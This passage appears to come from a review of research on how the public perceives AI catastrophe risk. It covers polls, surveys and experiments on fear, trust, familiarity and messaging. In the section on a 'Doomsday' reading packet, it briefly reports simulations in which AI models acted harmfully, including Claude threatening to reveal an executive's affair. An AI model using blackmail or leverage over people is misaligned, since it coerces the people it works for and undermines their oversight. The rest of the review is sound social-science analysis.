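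Those few people could account for most of the correlation. The published averages imply that being a safety researcher correlates at about -0.4 with calling the risks overstated. If it also correlates at a plausible 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, this alone would produce a correlation of -0.2 between knowing about the concept and calling the risks overstated.

Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None had a significant effect on their beliefs. With 87 people remaining, or about 22 per passage, the study could have detected only a large effect. The low response rate, about 10%, is another reason for caution, because experts with strong views on AI safety may have been the most willing to respond.

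A public event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026, gave people a longer introduction to the arguments. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI might cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event.

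Attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies continue largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of attendees chose the same range both times. The table shows how the changes varied with how much people had already heard about the arguments, excluding the one person who had heard nothing.

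| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most. This would be expected if the arguments persuaded them, since the other attendees had already taken those arguments into account, but newcomers may also have been the most willing to go along with a confident speaker. The study had no control group, such as people who attended a different talk, to show how much answers change for other reasons. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the study, both took part in the event they were evaluating, and Soares was promoting his own book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure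 to give higher estimates, even though the survey was anonymous.

Before the event, people who had heard more of the arguments did not give significantly higher or lower estimates than newcomers. If the arguments permanently raised people's estimates, those who knew the arguments well should have started with higher estimates. Perhaps the effect fades, or people who read a lot about AI risk also come across good counterarguments.

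The makeup of the audience could also have hidden a real link. Newcomers who spend an evening on a book with that title are probably more worried than most people who have never heard the arguments. Attendees' median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% for a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. With 89 people, a correlation also has to be stronger than about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so a link as weak as the one Field found could easily go undetected.

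Whether familiarity goes with more or less perceived risk seems to depend on what people are familiar with, though every link is weak or has a plausible explanation other than familiarity. People who use AI or work on it are generally less worried, while experts who know the case for catastrophe are more worried. Self-rated knowledge can go with either higher or lower perceived risk, which makes sense if "knowing about AI" means knowing how to write a good prompt to one person and knowing how AI could go wrong to another. Prediction 5 is therefore too broad. It fits personal use best, but even there it fits worries about privacy and jobs poorly.

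## Experiments that change messages or emotions

A survey can't easily show whether using chatbots reassures people or whether calmer people choose to use them. An experiment can, because the researchers decide who uses a chatbot or reads a particular message. Suppose they toss a coin for each of 1,000 people and give a frightening article about AI to everyone who gets heads. The two groups will then be about equally trusting, well informed and prone to worry, and similar in ways nobody thought to measure. If the readers then rate AI as more dangerous than the others do, by more than chance would normally produce, the article caused the difference.

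However, random assignment shows only the effect of the whole article, not whether it worked by frightening people or by telling them something they didn't know. Only the first explanation would support Prediction 4, that fear raises perceived risk.

### Uncertain risks in skin-cancer screening

*Does integral affect influence intentions to use artificial intelligence* (Tong and Sopory, 2019), an early experiment on AI, tested the affect heuristic on an autonomous system that screens people for skin cancer. Tong and Sopory randomly assigned 273 participants to six groups of about 45, each given a message that described either the risks or the benefits of the system as high, low or uncertain. They measured participants' feelings toward the AI (integral affect) separately from their background mood (incidental affect) so they could control for mood.

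People who read that the AI's risk was uncertain had more negative and less positive feelings toward it than people who read that the risk was low. They also rated its risk higher and its benefit lower. A message about risk therefore changed ratings of benefit, as the affect heuristic predicts and as the older experiment on nuclear power found.

But the word "uncertain" also conveys information. A patient who learns that nobody knows how often the system misses a tumor has good reason to see more risk in it, whatever she feels. She also has reason to see less benefit, since a screening test with an unknown error rate is less useful. Measuring feelings separately from mood rules out the possibility that some participants were just having a bad day, but not the possibility that they were responding to this information rather than to their feelings.

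Tong and Sopory found that participants' perceptions of the AI helped to explain how messages about risk affected their intention to use it. They found no such pattern for messages about benefits. But with groups of 45, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a weaker effect.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with much larger groups, totaling 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans on February 1, 2024; 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on May 21; and 4,800 Americans on June 13. They preregistered all three, meaning that they filed their hypotheses in advance.

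Three groups of participants read five headlines each, with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not style.

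The researchers asked about three things:

- capability: how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem
- likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years
- impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened

The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings, in points on the answer scale. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, about three p-values would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the last column adjusts for the number of tests.

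| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
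| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | May | 1–10 | -0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it. Ratings rose by 6% or 7% of the full range on the five-point scale, but by only about 3% on the ten-point scale, where the increase was no longer significant after the adjustment. The effect is therefore modest and depends partly on how researchers ask. The capability question is also hard to interpret, because someone who thinks that AI could destroy humanity but almost certainly won't has no obvious way to answer it. Hoes and Gilardi saw that the question might mix likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions in May.

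They mainly wanted to test a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. They found no consistent evidence for it. If anything, the existential headlines made people see AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, although this was clear only in February. The headlines may have given people a worse feeling about AI in general, or led them to conclude that AI is more powerful than they had thought and so can do more damage of every sort.

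The June ratings also show how people saw the risks when they had not been shown existential headlines. They rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, and AI as less capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, because human extinction would be worse than even widespread biased hiring. The Germans in Brauner and colleagues' survey showed similarly mild concern about extinction. In the June ratings, the top of the scale may also have been too low for people to rate extinction as worse. Prediction 6, that feelings about dreaded outcomes follow severity more than likelihood, depends on people seeing extinction as exceptionally bad, and these ratings provide little evidence that they do.

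### Fearful and hopeful articles

A student at the University of Oxford varied the emotional tone of a message about AI catastrophe for a master's dissertation, probably in the summer of 2023. The student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. Everyone in those three groups read that AI might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only these risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

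The fear article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. In the control group, 2% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. The share who chose the lowest rating was a third as large among readers of the fear article as in the control group. If each group had 300 people, about 6 in the control group and 27 in the fear group chose the highest rating, a far larger difference than chance would normally produce.

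The results for policy were different. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest for the hope article, but the differences between articles were not significant. Readers of the hope article found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Frightened people may want AI to stop, while people who think the danger is manageable have more reason to support an agency that would manage it.

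Comparing the articles with each other comes closer to testing the effect of fear than comparing readers with people who read nothing, because all the readers learned about the same danger. But the hope article also described efforts to reduce that danger, which gave even readers with no feelings on the subject a reason to see less risk. Each tone was also represented by only one article, so any other difference between the texts could have affected the results. The student acknowledged this and warned that the study had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

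The student also concluded that fear was the main reason the fear article raised perceived risk, using readers' own reports of what they felt. Random assignment doesn't protect this step, because the experiment determined who read the article but not who became afraid. In an invented example, 100 people read a frightening article and 100 don't:

1. Without the article, everyone rates the risk at 3 out of 7 and feels no fear.
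2. The article's arguments convince half of its readers. These 50 people raise their rating to 5, and then become afraid because of what they now believe. The other 50 stay calm and stay at 3.
3. The readers' average is now 4, one point above the control group's.
4. All the calm people give a rating of 3, whether they read the article or not. When the analysis holds fear constant, the effect of the article therefore disappears, and fear gets the credit for the whole point.

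Fear caused none of the change in ratings in this example, but a mediation analysis would attribute all of it to fear. The results would look the same if the article had first frightened the 50 people and their fear had then raised their ratings.

### Which messages people find compelling

People who come to see AI as dangerous won't necessarily act on that belief. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

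On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well and varied least. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

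Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their experience. The test didn't measure any of these. Based on the baseline ratings from 2024, a simpler explanation is that people thought extinction was less likely than job losses and so found it a weaker reason to act.

The method ranks messages only against each other, so a message could persuade people and still come last. Each theme also has only three messages, so one unpopular message can make a whole theme look unpopular. This nearly happened to mental health, where a message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real lowered the average. The other two messages were about as likely to be someone's favorite as their least favorite. Respondents also did not say how dangerous they thought AI was, before or after,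 so the result is compatible with the experiments in which longer texts about catastrophe raised perceived risk, and with the higher estimates that Kestin and Soares recorded after their event at Harvard.

A change of opinion also has to last to lead to action. The experiments with headlines and articles measured only immediate reactions, and work on other topics suggests that such effects shrink over time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people in September 2026, typically ten months after a persuasive conversation. Only about 14% of the AI conversations' original effect on attitudes remained, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

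### Information and authority in a frightening message

A newer experiment illustrates how much a frightening text can contain besides fear. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans with no background in computer science a packet of readings that they called "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from three texts:

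- an overview of ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe
- a news article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who left Google and warned of the dangers
- a report by Anthropic on simulations in which AI models behaved harmfully, including one in which its own model, Claude, threatened to reveal an executive's affair

The blackmail may well frighten a reader, but she also learns that models from several companies behaved badly in such tests and that Hinton, who helped create the technology, is worried about it. If she then sees more risk in AI, the facts and Hinton's authority could explain the change even if fear had no effect.

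After reading the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views of AI's effect on society had shifted than if they hadn't. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was 37. The result on loss of control, the topic closest to the packet's subject, was inconclusive.

These figures compare the same people before and after reading, so they do not make use of random assignment. The questions about safety testing also differed between the two surveys, which may explain some of the apparent loss of confidence. Comparing the changes in their answers with those of participants who answered the same questions but read neutral texts would remove this problem.

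The other 718 participants read about chatbots or recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues kept the content the same but randomly varied whether the text described the technology in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks". The wording made little or no difference to opinions. The researchers conclude that substance may matter more than style. That is plausible, but saying that an AI "thinks" isn't especially frightening, so the result doesn't show whether frightening language would matter.

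*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, that comes closer to varying the feeling alone. The 1,794 participants, from the US, the UK and Australia, each read a short story about a risk from AI, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that described the scale of the problem with statistics. Both versions raised concern, but the one about a victim raised it more. Participants also found that version more vivid, and differences in vividness statistically accounted for its larger effect on concern.

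A story about one victim gives readers less information about the size of a danger than good statistics do, so information about scale can't explain this result. This is probably the best evidence from these experiments that something other than the facts affects people's reactions to AI risk. But the outcome was concern, which is partly a feeling, and readers could become more concerned without thinking that harm is more likely. A detailed story also shows *how* an AI system could hurt someone, which is new information for readers who had never been able to imagine it.

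Pictures can frighten people while giving them even less information. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Some participants saw images of menacing film AIs, including a Terminator robot, while others saw virtual assistants, friendly-looking robots or no images. Participants also read a sentence about AI's promise, one about its dangers, both or neither.

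The images had no significant effect by themselves on support for AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 4. People who read the optimistic sentence were slightly more supportive than those who read the pessimistic one (2.59 and 2.41). Images and text did have an effect in combination, with support ranging from 2.70 for the optimistic sentence with virtual assistants to 2.22 for the pessimistic sentence with film villains. This gap of 0.48 overstates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 combinations. With about 120 people in each, chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 0.3. The experiment also measured support for AI rather than perceived risk, and it is unclear whether a picture of the Terminator frightens people.

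Another option is to test whether a message still persuades people without its facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. It changed their beliefs much less when told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Roughly halving the length of its replies made no clear difference, so the facts seem to account for most of the effect. An experiment on AI risk could use the same approach, comparing a message that gives the facts in a flat tone with a frightening one that contains no facts.

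People may also learn more from watching a system than from being told about it. In the driving experiment in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, giving participants information about risk did not significantly change how risky they found an automated vehicle, but seeing it make errors raised their ratings sharply. With about 70 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the information.

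### Fear from an unrelated source

A cleaner way to test prediction 4 is to frighten people with something unrelated to AI. *Investigation of the Effect of Incidental Fear Privacy Behavioral Intention* (2020) describes two common methods. Researchers can show a standard film clip, such as a scene from *The Shining*, or ask people to remember a frightening event. They then ask for a judgment on a different subject. The film clip contains no information about AI, so if people who watched it rated AI as more dangerous than people who watched a neutral clip, their emotional state would be the likely reason.

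Researchers have used this design with AI and automated systems, but apparently not to study how dangerous people think AI is. The closest experiments measured something else:

| Experiment | Emotions induced | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zieger and colleagues | Happiness, anger or neither, through a writing task | Trust in driving agents | Happiness mattered only for one kind of trust, and only with a reliable agent |
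| *Emotional Tides* | Certain emotional states | Trust in an automated aid and reliance on it | No significant relationship |
| *XAI explanation retention* | Fear or happiness, through remembering an event | Memory and understanding of an AI system's explanations | Not a test of trust or risk |

*Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (Zieger, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 48 students did a 12-minute writing task meant to influence their emotions, then used a driving simulator. A small robot gave them information that was either always correct or wrong a third of the time. Happy drivers with a reliable robot felt more of an emotional bond with the system, but emotion made no significant difference to trust based on evidence of the system's ability. With 16 people per emotion, the experiment could reliably detect only differences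 of about one standard deviation or more.

In *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, a dissertation, the induction produced some of the intended emotions, but these were unrelated to trust in the automated aid. A person's general tendency to trust strongly predicted initial trust. The memory experiment, *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025), gave participants five minutes to relive a frightening or happy event before an AI system explained its assessment of their attitude to risk. It shows that the method is practical with AI, and a question about the dangers of AI would have been easy to add.

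Evidence from other topics does not clearly predict the results of such a question. Marginal Revolution's *Emotions and Policy Views* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study with two nationwide US experiments, in which videos that induced negative emotions increased support for trade protection, immigration restrictions and climate policies. Anger had a much stronger effect than fear. But *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over* (Masters and colleagues, 2025) found carryover effects on decisions about risk only in men, and its results cast doubt on some of the links earlier researchers had reported between unrelated emotions and risk taking.

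Even if an experiment clearly showed that a horror film had no effect on ratings of AI, part of prediction 4 would remain open, because fear of AI itself could still affect them. People may set aside a feeling they know comes from a film. In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, but not when the researchers had first drawn their attention to the weather. An experiment on AI could similarly frighten everyone with the same clip and remind a random half that the clip might still be affecting them. If the people without the reminder rated AI as more dangerous than those who got it, they would probably be mistaking fear of the film for a reason to fear AI.

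## Whether belief in AI catastrophe follows the same pattern

Someone who has just watched a horror film might rate AI as more dangerous without thinking it more likely to end humanity. Most surveys that relate feelings or trust to perceived risk can't show this difference because their questions are about AI in general. The AIMS survey includes one statement about extinction but averages it with three about other harms.

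Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so people have little to go on except their general attitude to AI when they judge how likely one is. That attitude might therefore affect belief in catastrophe more than it affects everyday worries about AI. Or the effect might be weaker, because someone who hates AI for taking illustrators' work can still find extinction far-fetched.

### How the question changes the answer

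In April 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,000 adult US citizens about extinction from AI, and Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 2,444 US adults on the same subject. YouGov asked the first two questions in the table, and Rethink Priorities asked the other three.

| Question | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
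| How likely is AI to end the human race? | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 50 years? | Moderately likely or more | 22% |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 10 years? | Moderately likely or more | 9% |
| Which of these causes of extinction is the most likely? | AI | 4% |

The time limit matters a great deal because, without one, people may be thinking of the very distant future. Rethink Priorities also let people answer "slightly likely", which probably attracted some who would have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll. The 4% is so low partly because people could pick only one cause, and 42% picked nuclear war. Someone who thought AI was the second most likely cause would not be counted in the 4%.

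The question about concern is the hardest to interpret. Rethink Priorities points out that people may answer it by judging how probable extinction is, how bad it would be or how anxious they feel. When asked how much they worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, 72% of respondents said only a little or not at all.

The surrounding questions seem to matter much less. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults its question about concern right after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected, so for the smaller poll YouGov changed the order, added eight other possible causes of extinction and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. The result was 46% both times.

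Before the smaller poll named any causes, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. A few questions later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, although humanity can't be more likely to end through nuclear weapons than to end at all. Naming a cause probably makes the end easier to picture. If so, naming AI in a poll adds to the concern being measured.

Answers about likelihood can also be imprecise. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. According to Android Central, 61% in the same survey thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents called both likely. Both could be true, since criminals or armies might do terrible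 things with AI less intelligent than people. But the overlap suggests that many respondents reacted to each statement separately and had no settled forecast.

### Polls up to September 2026

YouGov has asked its question about concern several times, so its polls are the best guide to the trend. The table combines the first poll with results from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs (for late 2024) and YouGov's article on its June 2025 survey. The last column gives the percentage of respondents who expected AI's effects on society to be negative.

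| Date | Concerned that AI will end humanity | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | |
| November 2023 | 43% | |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |

Concern about extinction fell by ten points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, while AI systems became more capable, so it does not simply follow what AI can do. It then rose by seven points in about half a year, as general opinion of AI became more negative. This fits prediction 1, that people who dislike AI see more risk in it, but only for the public as a whole, because the people who became more negative may not be the ones who became more worried.

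Public attention to AI catastrophe rose sharply in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher said there was a more than one in ten chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years.

Two polls followed that month. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico, as The Express Tribune reported in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on September 30. The table compares them with the Yahoo poll and a survey of registered voters that Jain described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

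| Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October 23–27, 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May 29–June 3, 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| September 13–15, 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

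The polls worded their questions differently, so their results don't show that belief halved by June and then more than doubled. Calling a risk "moderate" is a much weaker claim than calling extinction "likely", and only 37% of Public First's respondents called the risk "significant" or "almost certain". Quinnipiac's statement that AI "could potentially threaten" survival is even easier to agree with.

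The September warnings may have raised concern about extinction, but these differences in wording make it impossible to say by how much. The warnings don't seem to have changed people's views of AI in everyday life. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%.

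People who worry about human survival may have human misuse of AI in mind rather than AI escaping control. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

### One general worry or a separate belief

In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. tested whether people who worry more about one AI topic also worry more about others. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about each of 16 topics on a scale from 0 to 4. The topics ranged from deepfakes, scams and job losses to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially everything.

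People who worried more about deepfakes or scams also tended to worry more about superintelligence. The correlations between topics were all positive and significant at p < 0.002, which requires an r of at least 0.15 in a sample of this size. They averaged 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half the variation.

But respondents rated all 16 topics on the same scale, one after another, so a habit of choosing high or low numbers would also produce a general factor. Dread of superintelligence also need not be fear of extinction, since an accountant may dread it only because it would make her skills worthless.

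Rethink Priorities separated general attitude toward AI from belief in catastrophe more clearly. In a regression, expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry about AI in daily life more strongly than expecting extinction within 50 years did. The researchers suggest that lost jobs are easier to imagine than extinction. They also note that the question about harm and good may cover every complaint a person has about AI, which would make it a better predictor of worry than a question about one outcome.

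In June 2023, Guingrich and Graziano asked 402 Americans directly about AI catastrophe, and most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). People who scored higher on neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious and upset) or loneliness had less favorable views of AI's large-scale impact. People who were more sociable, more agreeable or more comfortable with technology had more favorable ones.

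Neuroticism is a useful predictor because AI is unlikely to have made people neurotic, whereas believing in doom could make them afraid of AI. The outcome measure is a problem because two of its statements begin with "I worry", and anxious people will agree that they worry about many subjects. One of these statements, "I worry that AI is very bad", measures dislike more than a belief about the future.

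Guingrich and Graziano also randomly assigned some participants to talk to ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes before the survey. The abstract of *P(doom) versus AI optimism* links people's views to personality traits and familiarity with technology, but doesn't mention any effect of the conversation. If half the sample talked to a chatbot, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. It could have missed a smaller effect, or one that appears only after months of use.

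A 2018 study suggests that perceptions of everyday and catastrophic AI risks may have different predictors. Its 325 participants rated the risks of narrow AI, then judged how plausible and probable they found scenarios from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which AI gets better at deceiving people as it becomes more intelligent. The researchers also measured participants' narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy.

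Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted the perceived risks of narrow AI, even after controlling for broader personality traits. For Bostrom's scenarios, the three dark traits predicted perceived risk among people who said they knew about machine learning. Perhaps people need some idea of how AI works before their personality affects how they judge a story about a deceptive machine. But testing subgroups gives researchers more chances to find an effect by luck, so this result needs to be replicated.

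### Expecting the world to end

People may also believe in AI catastrophe because they expect a catastrophe of some kind. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, one in ten people were at least somewhat concerned about all nine listed causes of extinction, including alien invasion.

*End of world beliefs are common*, by Matthew Billet and three colleagues, examined this outlook in a preregistered study of 1,409 Americans from six groups: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers measured five aspects of these beliefs:

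- how soon the end will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence people have over it themselves
- emotional valence, or how good or bad the end will ultimately be

Risk researchers rarely ask whether people feel good or bad about a hazard, since nobody looks forward to most hazards. But some believers expect the end of the world to bring salvation, so they can be certain that it is coming and feel good about it. How people feel about a catastrophe can therefore be completely independent of how likely they think it is, which would be hard to predict from a theory based on nuclear power and pesticides.

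According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, people who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it perceived more risk and supported more extreme action. People who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention. These are beliefs about timing and causes, and the university's summary does not list emotional valence among the predictors of perceived risk.

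The study covered five categories of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological. The reported pattern is for all five combined, so the link with technological risk alone could be stronger or weaker, and technological risk includes much more than AI. Still, the result suggests one way people could come to believe in AI catastrophe regardless of whether they like or dislike AI. If they already expect humans to destroy the world soon, they may add AI to the list of ways it could happen.

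### The reasons people give

If belief in AI catastrophe came only from feelings, people would struggle to give reasons for it. In a 2023 survey, respondents said whether they agreed with that year's public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The 31% who disagreed then explained why, and the researchers sorted their answers into themes, with some answers containing more than one.

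| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable enough | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Someone may think that AI could well end humanity and still put climate change first, so people who disagree with the statement for this reason, the most common one, aren't necessarily rejecting the danger. "Not yet" and "humans will stay in control" are factual claims, and new evidence could change people's minds about them. Only the answers about benefits clearly resemble the affect heuristic, in which a good feeling about AI lowers its perceived risk. One person in that group disliked the "fearful/pessimistic approach".

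People don't always know why they believe something, though, and the researchers warn that some of these reasons may be rationalizations people came up with when asked. Someone who finds extinction implausible because they like AI would probably write "AI will not cause extinction" without mentioning that they like AI. The researchers also didn't analyze the reasons given by people who agreed, many of whom just restated that AI was a risk.

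### Expert warnings and political trust

Few people work out for themselves that AI might cause extinction. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020), by Neri and Cozman, examines how the idea spread on Twitter between 2007 and 2018. Users came to associate AI risk mostly with existential risk, which became a popular topic after the last quarter of 2014. Neri and Cozman attributed this to public statements by experts. No disaster had occurred that could have made people fear AI in this way.

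Twitter users are not representative of the public, and tweets show what people discussed more than what they believed. But if experts spread the idea, it matters whether people trust those experts. The Express Tribune reports that in the September 2026 Public First poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% considered the warnings marketing.

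People can believe a warning from someone they otherwise distrust. In September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% were both distrustful and concerned. This makes sense if they think an executive who admits his product is dangerous is speaking against his own interests.

Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an earlier round of research in which warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Respondents supported the six policies in the August 2026 test whether or not they worried about AI catastrophe.

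Concern about AI has only recently become partisan. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found almost no difference between the parties in perceived risk, and Travis M. found that political views did not predict overall concern. But in YouGov's survey of September 18–21, 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

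YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) provides the clearest comparison for extinction. The table shows this beside figures on confidence in AI to act in the public interest, from Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

| | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Concerned that AI will end humanity (from 2023):* liberals | 42% | 61% |
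| conservatives | 45% | 44% |
| *Confident in AI to act in the public interest (from late 2024):* Democrats | 56% | 44% |
| Republicans | 45% | 56% |

Democrats lost confidence in AI while liberals became more worried about extinction, which is consistent with prediction 3. Republicans gained about as much confidence as Democrats lost, yet conservatives' concern did not change. Growing confidence may have offset the effect of alarming news among conservatives, or trust may have had little to do with either trend.

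Trust in governments probably can't explain the whole 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives, since it would account for four or five points at most, judging by the AIMS data. Political leaders may also have an influence. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, and his supporters may follow him on this as they do on other subjects.

### The six predictions

The table shows how well the evidence supports each of the six predictions from research on older hazards. It includes only evidence about catastrophe or closely related fears, such as fear of superintelligence.

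| Prediction | Evidence on catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1. Dislike of AI goes with higher perceived risk | Supports it for concern; unclear for likelihood |
| 2. Perceived risk and benefit run opposite | Mostly missing |
| 3. Trust lowers perceived risk, most of all among people who know little | Mixed on the first half; missing on the second |
| 4. Fear and dread raise perceived risk | Weak support |
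| 5. Familiarity lowers perceived risk | Contradicts it for use; mixed for knowledge |
| 6. Feeling follows severity more than likelihood | Mostly contradicts it |

The support for prediction 1 comes from questions about worry and concern, which partly measure feelings. People who dislike AI may also put a higher probability on extinction, but these questions don't test that. The German survey of 71 scenarios is a reason for caution, because the public did not expect the developments it disliked any more than the ones it liked.

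Prediction 2 may fail for catastrophe. Scenarios in which AI ends humanity usually involve extremely capable systems, and the same capability could cure diseases. Anyone who expects AI to become that powerful has a reason to expect both great benefits and great danger. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction were building the technology, presumably because they thought it would do a lot of good. Perceived risk and benefit might therefore be inversely related among people who judge AI by a general feeling, but not among people who think mainly about its power.

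Two findings are consistent with prediction 4. A survey linked neuroticism to negative views of AI, and in an Oxford dissertation, a frightening article raised ratings of existential risk more than a hopeful one did. But the survey's outcome was partly a measure of worry, and the articles differed in content as well as tone.

#### Frequent users who worry more

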